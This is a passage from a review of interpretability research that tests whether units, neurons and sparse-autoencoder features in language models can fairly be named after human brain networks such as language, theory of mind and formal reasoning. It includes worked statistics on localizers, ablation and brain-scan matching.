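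The selection was reliable, in that the lists of units selected from two halves of the material for one phenomenon shared between 63% and 95% of their units. Silencing a phenomenon's units lowered accuracy on new sentences by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek, so the same procedure found units that mattered a lot for accuracy in one model and very little in another. When the researchers silenced 5% of units instead of 1%, accuracy fell by 15.2 points for the selected units and 12.7 for random ones, so little of the drop was specific to the selected units.

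The lists show which phenomena use the same units. Pairs of tests on agreement between a determiner and a noun, as in "these books", shared 69% of their units. The figure was 40% for subject–verb agreement and 23% for agreement between words like "herself" and the person they refer to. These three types of agreement also shared 15% to 23% of their units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with other grammatical phenomena. The same pattern appeared in Russian and, less clearly, in Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units for subject–verb agreement.

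"Agreement" is therefore a better name for these units than "syntax". Linguists also group other phenomena, such as the rules for quantifiers like "more than", but the tests within those groups shared hardly any units. No unit in any model was on the list for all 67 phenomena, and the most general one, in Gemma, was on 52. In the human language network, by contrast, Fedorenko and colleagues find that every part processes both grammar and word meaning.

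Even the label "agreement" may be too narrow, because some units may respond to unexpected words in general. The researchers replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning of a sentence but not its grammar. The units that responded to these substitutions overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, only slightly less than the lowest overlap between two types of agreement.

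### Units for mathematics and social reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localizers for two other human brain networks. For the multiple-demand network, they compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. For the theory-of-mind network, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, using only ten of each. They silenced the top 1% of units in ten models and looked for a larger drop in performance on harder mathematics problems or on questions about false beliefs. They found evidence of specialized reasoning units in three models and specialized social units in four.

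In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues ran a larger test with 16 models, five of which also accept images. They silenced the 1% of units with the highest activation, the 1% with the lowest, or a random 1%, then gave the models three tests about false beliefs and three about mathematics.

Silencing the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than silencing the other units on any test. On one mathematics test, silencing the units with the lowest activation lowered accuracy significantly more. This can happen because values in the residual stream can be negative, so a unit with a low activation isn't necessarily inactive. But it does mean that the localizer failed to find the units that mattered most.

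The researchers then silenced the "mathematics" units during the social tasks. On all three tests about false beliefs, this hurt performance more than silencing the "social" units did. A prediction based on the units' names would have been wrong each time.

Ten stories per condition may be too few. With ten items per condition, 1% of units with no preference will reach a t of about 2.55 by chance, which is an apparent d′ of 1.14 (2.55 divided by √(10/2)). That 1% is as many units as the whole network is supposed to contain. With 240 items per condition, 1% of such units will reach a d′ of only 0.21 by chance, so the sentence localizer can detect much weaker preferences than the social one.

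*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem with 1,400 new items that GPT-5 wrote in the style of those from brain studies. The items covered false beliefs, beliefs during economic games, moral judgments and the intentions behind what people say. The researchers silenced the units selected with these items in 20 models, and compared the effect with silencing units that had shown almost no preference.

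Silencing the social units lowered performance on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.25 on the scale of the statistical model, only 0.06 more than silencing the control units did. The difference is statistically credible, but most of the drop was unrelated to the units' social preference. If the scale is log-odds, as is usual for this type of model, accuracy that starts at 70% would fall to 65.9% with the control units silenced and to 64.5% with the social units silenced.

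Silencing the same units also affected performance on pragmatics, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that models use shared mechanisms to reason about minds and to interpret speakers. But silencing the units had a similar effect on a task that only required tracking which object is in which box. False-belief stories usually involve an object that somebody moves, so "object tracking" might describe some of these units better than "theory of mind".

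The location of the units also depended on the localizer. Units for communicative intent were mostly in the last layers, while those for false beliefs were in the middle and late layers. In people, different tests of this kind activate the same brain region, which is a good reason to give that region one name, but that reason does not apply to the models.

### Ranking neurons by their contribution

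A localizer can pick out units whose preference has no effect on the model's output. Researchers can instead rank units by how much they affect the answer, which can lead to different conclusions. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese and to English. When it ranked neurons by their estimated effect, removing the Chinese ones hurt performance in Chinese significantly more than in English in all 17 models, while the corresponding result for English was unreliable. When it ranked them by activation, the result for each language was significant in seven of nine models.

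Han and colleagues study named networks by ranking neurons by their effect. They test six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, each consisting of pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers. Because they study feed-forward neurons, they avoid the outlier coordinates of the residual stream.

| Domain | Tasks | Example of a pair | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
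| Language | 8 | The actresses… / The actress… | stand / stands |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 = / 130 − 129 = | 3 / 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck in a bath / an iron chain in a pool | floats / sinks |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition / Ali lost it | joyful / sad |

For each neuron, attribution patching estimates what would happen if the neuron's value for the original problem changed to its value for the alternative:

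attribution = (z_original − z_alternative) × g

Here z is the neuron's value just before the model answers. The gradient g is the rate at which the model's preference for the original answer rises as z increases. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 for "The actresses" and 1 for "The actress", and g is 0.5. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. A neuron with the same two values but a gradient of 0 has an attribution of 0, because its value doesn't affect the model's choice of verb.

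A neuron with a value of 4 for both sentences also scores 0, whatever its gradient. If g is 0.5, silencing this neuron would change the model's preference by about 4 × 0.5 = 2, twice the attribution of the first neuron. The method therefore finds neurons that carry the difference between two problems and misses neurons that the model needs for both. The method is also approximate because the gradient may change as z changes.

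For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's attributions over all the pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which was 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model. They then measured how much the lists for different tasks overlapped.

### How many neurons do two tasks share?

The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. These figures are Jaccard indices, which divide the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. If two lists of 100 neurons have 20 in common, the index is 20/180, or 11%, although each list shares 20% of its neurons with the other. For lists of equal length, the share in common is

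share = 2J / (1 + J)

where J is the Jaccard index. Two tasks in the same domain therefore share about 23% of their top neurons, and two tasks in different domains share about 6%. In Llama-3.1-70B, where each list has 2,294 neurons, that is about 520 and 130 neurons. (These conversions start from averages, so they slightly overstate the true average shares.)

Two random lists would share only 0.1% of their neurons, or about two neurons in Llama-3.1-70B. Tasks in the same domain share about 230 times as many neurons as chance predicts, and tasks in different domains share nearly 60 times as many, so the domains clearly differ but also clearly overlap. Choosing at random from the whole model underestimates the overlap expected by chance, because the top neurons lie mostly in the middle and late layers. But even if every list came from the same fifth of the model, two lists would share only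 0.5% of their neurons by chance.

Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with shorter and longer lists. The table converts their results to shares.

| Neurons on each list | Shared within a domain | Shared across domains | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 23% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Top 0.1% | 23% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Top 1% | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| Top 5% | 25% | 19% | 5% |

The contrast between domains fades as the lists grow, only partly because longer lists overlap more by chance. At the widest threshold, after subtracting the 5% expected by chance, two tasks from different domains share about 14% of their neurons, compared with about 20% for tasks from the same domain. Han and colleagues conclude that specialization is concentrated in the neurons with the strongest effects. The label "social neuron" may therefore describe the top 0.1% reasonably well, but the top 5% much less well.

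To see whether the four domains emerge from the data, the researchers had an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups by their overlap. They set the number of groups in advance, but not which tasks belonged together. The resulting groups matched the researchers' own domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 means two groupings are identical and about 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts.

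Hanna and colleagues had found weaker divisions in five smaller models. They compared the circuits for five tasks on the form of language and five that require facts or reasoning. The median overlap between two circuits, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.15 when both were for form tasks and 0.11 when the circuits were for one task of each kind, so the form tasks hardly stood out as a group.

A second test separated the tasks better. The researchers kept only the circuit for one task and measured how much of the model's performance on another task survived. The median was 11% for two form tasks, compared with 1% and 5% for the two ways of pairing a form task with a reasoning task. The two kinds of task do differ, but a circuit for one form task still preserves little of the model's performance on another, which is another reason to doubt that a single "language network" handles them all.

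### What happens when the neurons change

Han and colleagues also tested whether one task's neurons matter for other tasks. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, gave the model a problem from a second task, and replaced those neurons' values with their values on the alternative version of that problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not. The drop was larger within a domain in all six models.

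The language neurons were the most selective. Changing them lowered scores by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point elsewhere. The evidence for selectivity was least convincing for the social neurons. Changing them lowered scores by 7.9 points on social tasks and 2.0 on others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The size of these losses depends on the replacement value. A value from the alternative problem removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The researchers repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B, using average values and zeros instead. The table gives the loss in percentage points on other tasks from the same domain, with the loss on tasks from other domains in brackets.

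| Neurons | Values from the alternative problem | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

The selectivity appears with all three methods, which is strong evidence that it is real. Without the information in the physical or social neurons, the model lost less than four points on related tasks. It can therefore mostly do these tasks without the neurons, although their signal can mislead it. Damage to a region of the human brain is more like the last column than the first, so the headline figure of 25.9 points overstates the resemblance to a brain lesion.

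### Is it reasoning or something simpler?

Tasks in the same domain might share neurons only because their prompts use similar words. To check, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by prompt similarity. With the best of four similarity measures, the groups matched the domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half the figure for groups based on neurons. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted.

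The researchers then applied the same method to GPT-2-small, an early model with 124 million parameters. The model solved 77% of the pairs in the language tasks but only 3% to 9% in the other domains, because it tended to give the same answer to both problems in a pair. Its neurons were much less clearly divided by domain, and most of this division disappeared when the researchers left out the language tasks. The test material alone therefore does not explain the division.

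These controls don't rule out the possibility that the neurons help output the answer rather than work it out. The method measures neurons just before the model responds, when the answers to most arithmetic tasks are numbers and those to several social tasks are emotions. Two tasks could share neurons that make one number more likely than another without sharing any calculation. Comparing the prompts doesn't test this explanation because the comparison leaves out the answers. GPT-2 doesn't test it either, because a model that gives the same answer to both problems would show no difference related to the answer. Arithmetic does group with code and logic tasks whose answers are often words, which is evidence against this explanation. A stronger test would use problems that need different kinds of reasoning but have the same possible answers.

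### Does the model mirror the brain?

Han and colleagues have a serious argument for their conclusion that the models have the same modular organization as the human brain. Six models from four families, trained only on text and instructions, developed similar divisions between neurons for language and neurons for social reasoning, though nobody designed them to. The overlaps between tasks were also highly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. When unrelated systems develop the same solution, as bats and birds did with wings, the shared problem is a likely cause.

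Language models may also help explain why the brain is modular. One theory is that specialization saves energy, because only a few neurons have to be active for any given task. That wouldn't explain specialization in a language model, which performs the same calculations however many of its neurons are active. Han and colleagues propose that the benefit is less interference. Predicting the next word of a detective novel may require logic, physics and an understanding of motives at once, and these signals are easier to keep apart if they use different neurons. Separate neurons also let a model learn about one subject without overwriting what it has learned about another. These benefits would apply equally to brains and language models.

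The evidence that modularity emerges without pressure to save energy is good, but the evidence that the modules match the brain's is much weaker. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains according to what neuroscientists know about each brain network in general, and they acknowledge that nobody has scanned people's brains during many of these tasks. The study therefore shows that models group the tasks much as the researchers expected brains to.

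The formal reasoning neurons are a particularly poor match for the multiple-demand network, to which the researchers compare them. That network responds to many kinds of difficult task, but changing these neurons in the models lowered scores by 32.0 points on other formal tasks and by only 3.0 points elsewhere. The name "formal reasoning" therefore suits them much better than "multiple demand".

Han's language neurons also differ from the language network that AlKhamissi and colleagues found. Without that network, a model could not do anything in words, but changing the language neurons hardly affected reasoning. In one demonstration, Han's team set the top 5% of language neurons to zero and asked about an old rubber band. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When the team silenced the physical reasoning neurons instead, the model's grammar was correct but its physics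 was wrong.

The contrasts explain much of this difference. Telling a sentence from a string of non-words requires almost all of a model's language abilities. Han's pairs are all well formed, so neurons for basic reading have similar values for both problems in a pair and receive low scores. Five of the eight language tasks also test agreement, and a sixth tests plurals. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that agreement shares units in a way that most other grammar does not, so a broader choice of language tasks might have produced a less unified group. Because "language" refers to two different sets of units, a reader cannot tell from the name which set a researcher means.

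### What a domain's name says about one neuron

The overlaps also give an estimate of how often a neuron from one domain appears in another. On average, a physical task shares 22.5% of its neurons with each of the eight other physical tasks, so a neuron on its list appears on an average of 8 × 0.225 = 1.8 of their lists. Physical tasks share only 9.0% with each task from another domain, but there are 37 of those, so the neuron also appears on an average of 37 × 0.090 = 3.3 lists outside its domain. The table gives the same estimates for all four domains.

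| Domain of the neuron's task | Other lists in the same domain | Lists in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 1.3 of 7 | 0.8 of 38 |
| Formal reasoning | 4.7 of 19 | 1.6 of 26 |
| Physical reasoning | 1.8 of 8 | 3.3 of 37 |
| Social reasoning | 1.3 of 8 | 2.2 of 37 |

For physical and social reasoning, the average neuron matters for more tasks outside its domain than for other tasks inside it. This is partly because the study includes more tasks outside each domain. Any single task is still more likely to share the neuron if it comes from the same domain. The averages may also combine a few neurons that appear on dozens of lists with many that appear on only one. But the label "physical reasoning neuron" is clearly a statement about probabilities, as a region's name was for the mouse neurons.

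A neuron's rank on a list also doesn't show how consistently it contributes to the task. Suppose one neuron has an attribution of 0.01 on each of 1,000 problems, and another has an attribution of 1 on ten of them and 0 on the rest. Both total 10, so they rank equally. The first may help with subject–verb agreement in general, while the second may respond only to the word "actresses".

The lists also do not cover what a neuron does outside the 46 tasks. As with the compact circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, every one of these neurons could be polysemantic. To find out, researchers would have to record what else activates them across ordinary text.

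## Units named after the brain networks they match

Localizers and ablation test the units that receive a name. Some researchers instead compare a model's units with brain recordings and name them after the brain network whose signal they resemble. Others choose a network's name first and train a module to fit it. Neither method tests what the units do before naming them, so they need to be tested afterwards.

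### Matching units to brain scans

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, linked groups of units in BERT and three generations of Llama to networks in the human brain. They used public scans of 59 people who had listened to the same spoken story. They call the units artificial neurons, but they recorded the output of each feed-forward layer, not its hidden units. BERT has 9,216 of them and each Llama model has 131,072. The procedure has six steps:

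1. Give the model a transcript of the story and record each unit's value at every token.
2. Average these values over the tokens that fall within each scan, then delay and smooth the result, because blood oxygen changes several seconds after neural activity.
3. Find 64 patterns over time that, in weighted sums of a few patterns each, approximate the responses of all the units. Assign each unit to the pattern with the largest weight.
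4. For every voxel in every person, find the weighted sum of the same 64 patterns that best reproduces the voxel's signal.
5. For each pattern, map the voxels where its weight is reliably above chance across the 59 people.
6. Compare this map with 17 known brain networks and label the pattern with those it overlaps.

A unit therefore gets its label indirectly, because it resembles a pattern that helps to reproduce a brain network's signal. Together, the 64 patterns account for about 50% of the variation in Llama's units and 60% in BERT's, but the single pattern that determines a unit's label may account for much less.

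Most patterns matched several networks. Pattern 9 in Llama 3, for example, was associated with higher activity in the language network and two "salience" networks, which help direct attention to important events, and with lower activity in part of the visual cortex. Sun and colleagues interpret such combinations as cooperation and competition between brain networks. They also make the units hard to name, because calling the units behind pattern 9 "language units" would ignore three of its four labels.

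Patterns with the same labels were not very similar either. In Llama 3, three patterns were associated with higher activity in the lateral visual cortex and lower activity in the language network. Their average pairwise correlation was 0.236, so one pattern predicts only about 6% of the variation in another. The researchers argue that newer models are better organized, partly because these correlations varied less in Llama 3 (a standard deviation of 0.02) than in BERT (0.21). But this comparison is weak evidence because three patterns form only three pairs.

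The researchers fitted and assessed the match on a single story and did not silence any units. The labels therefore describe a statistical resemblance, and it is unknown whether the units behind a "language" pattern matter more for language than other units do.

### A method from brain imaging without brain data

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) borrowed independent component analysis from neuroscience but used no brain recordings. The method treats a set of signals as a mixture of sources and looks for sources that are as statistically independent as possible. Neuroscientists apply it to brain scans to find voxels that vary together. Liu and colleagues applied it to the outputs of feed-forward layers in three language models and called each resulting group of units a "functional network".

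They extracted ten template networks from a pooled set of texts, then searched for them in individual news articles, encyclopedia entries, mathematics problems and computer programs. A network counted as a match if its Jaccard index with a template exceeded 0.2. Two networks of equal size pass this threshold if they share more than a third of their units.

Across the four kinds of text, GPT-2 has a total of 2,716 matches, Qwen2.5-3B has 648 and ChatGLM3-6B has only 19. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks and short texts are not enough to recover them. That may be right, but 19 matches are poor evidence that ChatGLM3-6B has stable networks. Like k-means, the method returns the requested number of groups whether or not the model has that many distinct networks.

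The ablation results are stronger. Masking certain networks, which typically contained less than 2% of the units, significantly impaired performance. The researchers could also match the full model's performance while keeping less than a tenth of the units. Some of these networks clearly matter for the model's performance, but they have numbers instead of names, and a general loss of performance is not enough to tell what distinguishes network 3 from network 7.

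### When the unit and the brain region follow something else

A unit can predict a brain region's signal because both follow a third property of the stimulus. Suppose that people listen to eight passages of a story, four of which contain dialogue. An artificial unit responds to the word "said". One brain region is active when listeners think about the characters, and another responds to the different voices that the narrator puts on. All three tend to be more active during dialogue:

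| Passage | Dialogue | Unit | Social region | Auditory region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Yes | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Yes | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | Yes | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | No | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | No | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | No | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | No | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each column of responses has a mean of 3. For the unit and the social region, subtracting 3 from each value, multiplying the two results for each passage and adding up the products gives 8. The squared differences from the mean add up to 16 in each column, so the correlation is 8/√(16 × 16) = 0.5. The unit's correlation with the auditory region is also 0.5. But its correlation with either region is 0 among the four passages with dialogue, and also 0 among the four without.

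The partial correlation measures what remains of a match after accounting for a third property:

partial correlation = (r_ub − r_ud × r_bd) / √[(1 − r_ud²)(1 − r_bd²)]

Here u is the unit, b the brain region and d the presence of dialogue. The unit and the social region each correlate with dialogue at 0.71, and 0.71 × 0.71 is 0.5, so the numerator is 0. Even if the unit and the region correlated with each other at 0.6, the partial correlation would be only (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2.

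A researcher might call this unit a "social unit" after comparing it only with the social region, or an "auditory unit" after comparing it only with the auditory region. Both names would be wrong, because the unit detects the word "said".

Conversely, two units that match the same region need not resemble each other. If each has a correlation of 0.5 with the region, their correlation with each other can be as low as −0.5, which happens when the region's signal is exactly the sum of the two units' responses. So it is unsurprising that Sun's patterns with identical labels had so little in common.

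Scanning more people does not solve the third-property problem. Everyone hears the dialogue at the same moments, so the misleading correlation recurs in every listener. The agreement among Sun's 59 participants shows that the match is consistent, but not what causes it. The researchers could have used stories in which the candidate properties vary separately, or checked whether a unit still helps to predict the region after accounting for simple properties such as dialogue, but they did neither.

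If a unit and the face area match because both respond to the presence of faces, then "face unit" may be a good name. A match can suggest a name, but researchers need separate evidence that the unit and the region share the property the name describes.

### Features matched to voxels

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, trained a sparse autoencoder for every layer of six vision models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a few active features. The researchers then correlated each feature's activity with the signal from each brain voxel in eight people, who had each viewed up to 10,000 photographs.

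The highest correlation was 0.76, but the best match for each voxel averaged only 0.24 across voxels and people, so the best feature typically explained about 6% of a voxel's variation. Searching through so many features also raises the best correlation by chance. One of the models has 12 layers with 12,288 features each, or 147,456 candidates. If none of them were related to the voxel, the best correlation over 9,000 photographs would still be about 0.05. The average match is well above that, so chance does not explain it, but a third property might.

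Mao and colleagues collected some separate evidence for the names. They took the features that best matched regions for faces, bodies, scenes, words and food, and looked at the photographs that activated each feature most. These photographs fitted the regions' names, but they don't show what activates each feature more weakly.

Some features matched more than one region. The feature closest to the face area and the one closest to the body area had similar maps across the cortex, which Mao and colleagues attribute to a preference for both faces and bodies. The feature closest to the food area also resembled early visual cortex, which responds to simple properties such as edges. They suggest that recognizing food requires a lot of this simple information. The feature may instead respond to colours or textures common in pictures of food. The main text reports no experiment that distinguishes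 between these explanations, and no ablation to test what the features contribute to the vision model.

### Do expert models fit the corresponding brain regions?

Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, tested the property in the name more directly. They made a model specialize in one kind of content and checked which brain regions it then predicted better. They made six "experts" from each of three language models, for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content, once with prompts and once with further training.

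The researchers used Neurosynth, a database that maps where studies mentioning a term tend to report brain activity, to find the region for each subject. For each region, they ranked the six experts by how much better each predicted activity inside the region than outside it. If the names meant nothing, a region's own expert would have an average rank of 3.5. They subtracted the actual average from 3.5 and called the result displacement. If the matching experts rank 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 in their regions, their average is 2.5 and the displacement is 1.

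Displacement was positive in all 18 combinations of model, method and brain dataset, and statistically significant in 12. (One dataset had only five regions, so the rank expected by chance there was 3.) The highest value, 1.56, came from a dataset of three people. Averaged over all 62 people, displacement ranged from 0.17 to 0.49, depending on the model and method. The advantage was also small in absolute terms, as the matching expert's predictions had a correlation with the brain signal only about 0.001 higher than the other experts' predictions did. In the largest dataset, specializing Llama changed its accuracy over the whole brain by 1% or less.

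The small size of the effect makes the controls important, and this study has the best set of them. The researchers compared the experts with five other families of models:

- models with random changes to their weights
- models trained on the same mixture of all six subjects
- models with prompts about irrelevant expertise, such as restoring typewriters
- models trained on odd styles, such as pirate English
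- models that received only a list of words from each subject

The mixed-data control shows how much displacement can arise among models that don't differ in subject. In 14 of the 18 combinations, the real experts scored higher than 95% of the possible pairings of these control models with regions. The word lists address the third-property problem, because a model and a brain region might match only through words such as "friend" and "mother". The prompted experts beat the word lists in seven of nine comparisons. In the other two, which were the story datasets with Qwen, the word lists did as well or better. Vocabulary does not explain most of the results, though it may explain those two.

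Sourati and colleagues also found that a model can behave like an expert without matching the expected brain region. Spatial experts made with prompts had an average displacement of 0.86 for their own region in the two story datasets. Those made with further training had a displacement of 0, although tests of their text showed that they had also specialized. Sourati and colleagues named whole models, so even a successful match does not identify which units are "social" or "spatial".

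### Modules that get their names before training

A designer can also decide in advance what a module should do. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues divided the layers of pretrained language models into four experts, for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. Each expert corresponds to a brain network, and a router chooses which expert processes each token.

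The researchers first trained the experts on 3,055 examples selected to give each one its specialty. The experts kept these specialties through later training on general data. Removing an expert substantially lowered performance on tests that needed its specialty, but removing the social expert improved results in mathematics. The researchers could also change the model's behaviour by sending more tokens to a chosen expert, for example to favour social over logical reasoning.

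These results support the functional part of the names much better than a correlation with a scan would. The improvement from removing an expert needs some caution, though, because on two collections of tests the reported score is the best one obtained with all the experts present or with any one removed. It therefore cannot be lower than the intact model's score.

The evidence that the experts resemble brain networks is weaker. Localizers from neuroscience only partly recovered the named experts, and the theory-of-mind localizer was not robust enough to find social units reliably. AlKhamissi and colleagues have not tested whether the logic or social expert predicts activity in its own brain network, because few suitable scans exist. Their design performed as well as or better than models without such specialization, but they note that the same method could divide a model by technical field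 or by language. A successful "social" module therefore shows that training can produce the intended specialty, but it does not show that the brain's division is the best one to copy.

*FPED* (2026) describes a program that reconstructs pictures from brain activity, again with experts assigned to brain networks. It supports the experts' names with heatmaps of what they respond to and with the weights the router gives them for text and images. Such weights can be misleading. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) masked experts in Command A+, a language model with 128 experts, to test whether those that seemed specialized really were, and found that most of the apparent modularity disappeared.

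### Using a brain readout to choose experts

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, combined brain recordings with seven small expert modules, which they added to three existing models that accept video, sound and text. They named the modules after seven brain networks, such as "visual", "limbic" and "default", and kept the models' original weights fixed.

The training material came from the sitcom *Friends*, which four people had watched in a scanner. The researchers cut the episodes into eight-second clips and labelled each clip with the network whose activity rose furthest above its usual level. A language model then wrote a question about the clip, meant to require the abilities associated with that network. Each expert trained only on the questions for its own network. A readout fitted to the scans used the model's internal activity to predict how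 strongly each brain network would respond to an input. The router received this prediction when it set the experts' weights.

The names are based on unreliable labels. When the researchers labelled the clips separately using two pairs of viewers, the two sets of labels matched for 35% of the clips, compared with 14% expected by chance. All four viewers agreed on only 6%. The content of the questions also depended on how the language model characterized a "limbic" or "default" ability, so the experts learned from descriptions of the networks as well as from the scans.

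The experts nevertheless improved accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and public benchmark, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. They beat experts with random starting weights in 14 of the 15, by an average of 3.3 points. Both kinds of expert were trained on each benchmark, but only the brain-based experts had first been trained on the *Friends* questions. Their advantage might therefore come from the extra training rather than from grouping the questions by brain network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and propose training experts on the same questions grouped randomly or by cognitive subject. Without that control, the results do not show that grouping them by brain network helped.

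The routing tests have a similar limitation. On unseen episodes, the router's first choice was the matching expert for 26% to 30% of questions, nearly twice the rate expected if its choices were unrelated to the labels. When the researchers trained it with the networks' labels rotated or with no information about the networks, the figure was 9% to 16%, so the router had learned something about the labels. Rotating the labels also lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points, although the drop was not significant in one of the three models. But rotation sends questions to experts trained on different ones, which could lower accuracy however the researchers grouped the questions. On the public benchmarks, using the real brain readout instead of a shuffled one added little in most cases. Most of the benefit came from what the experts had learned beforehand.

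Zhang and colleagues also tested the features that best predicted brain activity. In Qwen3-Omni, setting 98 of these features to zero lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 61.3% to 51.7%. This drop was 9.1 points larger than the drop from removing 98 other features with similar average activity. Across five benchmarks, the extra loss was only 1.7 points, and in the other two models it was close to zero. The Qwen3-Omni result may partly reflect an imperfect control, because the comparison features were less active on individual tokens.

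This ablation removed the features for all seven networks together, so it cannot show that "visual" features do anything different from "limbic" ones. Han and colleagues' one-task-at-a-time design could test each network's name separately, for example by removing only the "visual" features and checking whether performance drops most on visual questions.

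## Naming features instead of neurons

A unit that responds to both cats and cars has no good one-word name. If it responds to both because of superposition, cats and cars each have their own direction across many units, and researchers can try to find those directions and name them "cats" and "cars" instead of naming the units. Their main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

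A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activity of a larger one. Its first half, the encoder, turns the larger network's unit values into a longer list of numbers, most of which are 0. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original values from that list as well as it can. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form:

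f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x holds the values of the model's units at one token, f is the longer list, and x̂ is the reconstruction. W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants. In the simplest version, σ replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of W_dec is a direction across the model's units, and the full set of directions is called the dictionary. The decoder adds up a few of these directions, each multiplied by its number in f.

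Training reduces a loss with two main parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second part penalizes activity in the list. A larger λ leaves fewer numbers active. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the numbers and lengthening the directions. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest numbers.

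The earlier example with two units shows why the penalty helps. Cats had the direction (1, 0), cars (−0.5, 0.87) and violins (−0.5, −0.87). One dictionary contains these three directions. Another contains the directions of the units: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both can exactly rebuild an input that has a single feature. For cars, however, the first dictionary needs one active number, 1, while the second needs two, 0.5 and 0.87. If the three features are equally common and appear one at a time, the average penalty is 1λ for the first dictionary and 1.25λ for the second. Training therefore favours the first, without any labelled inputs.

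Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a "feature", but they also use that word for a property of the input that the network represents. Leask and colleagues call the entries "latents" to distinguish the two, since an entry is only a direction and a rule for when it is active. Training does not take meaning into account, so a person or a language model names each entry afterwards, usually from the texts that activate it most. These names therefore have the same weaknesses as neuron labels written the same way.

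### Do features form lobes?

A dictionary can contain many thousands of features, and researchers have looked for larger groups among them. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tested whether features that are active in the same stretches of text also have similar directions. They called the groups "lobes". Their main dictionary had about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, with an average of 41 active at a time. They found the lobes in four steps:

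1. Run 50,000 documents through the model, using up to four blocks of 256 tokens from each.
2. Record which features are active in each block.
3. Calculate how strongly each pair of features tends to occur together.
4. Have a clustering algorithm divide the features into a chosen number of groups, using only the results of step 3.

For step 3, they compared five measures and had the most success with the phi coefficient:

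φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here a is the number of blocks with both features, b is the number with only the first, c is the number with only the second, and d is the number with neither. If two features are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks and share 80 of them, φ is (80 × 880 − 20 × 20)/90,000, or 0.78. If they share only the 10 blocks expected by chance, φ is 0. A simpler measure, the share of blocks in which the features are both present or both absent, would be 82% even in the second case, because most blocks have neither.

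With two groups, one lobe was most active on computer code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three groups, the English lobe mostly split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary debates, and one for scientific papers. The lobe for code and mathematics appeared with all five measures.

The clustering ignored the features' directions, so Li and colleagues could use the directions as a separate test. They regrouped the features by the similarity of their directions alone and measured how much information one grouping gives about the other. This measure was 954 standard deviations above its average for shuffled labels. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. On features left out of its training, its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers given random directions.

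These figures rule out chance, but the two groupings could still differ on many features. With 16,000 features in two equal groups, agreement on about 64% of them (chance gives 50%) would already score some 950 standard deviations above shuffled labels on this measure.

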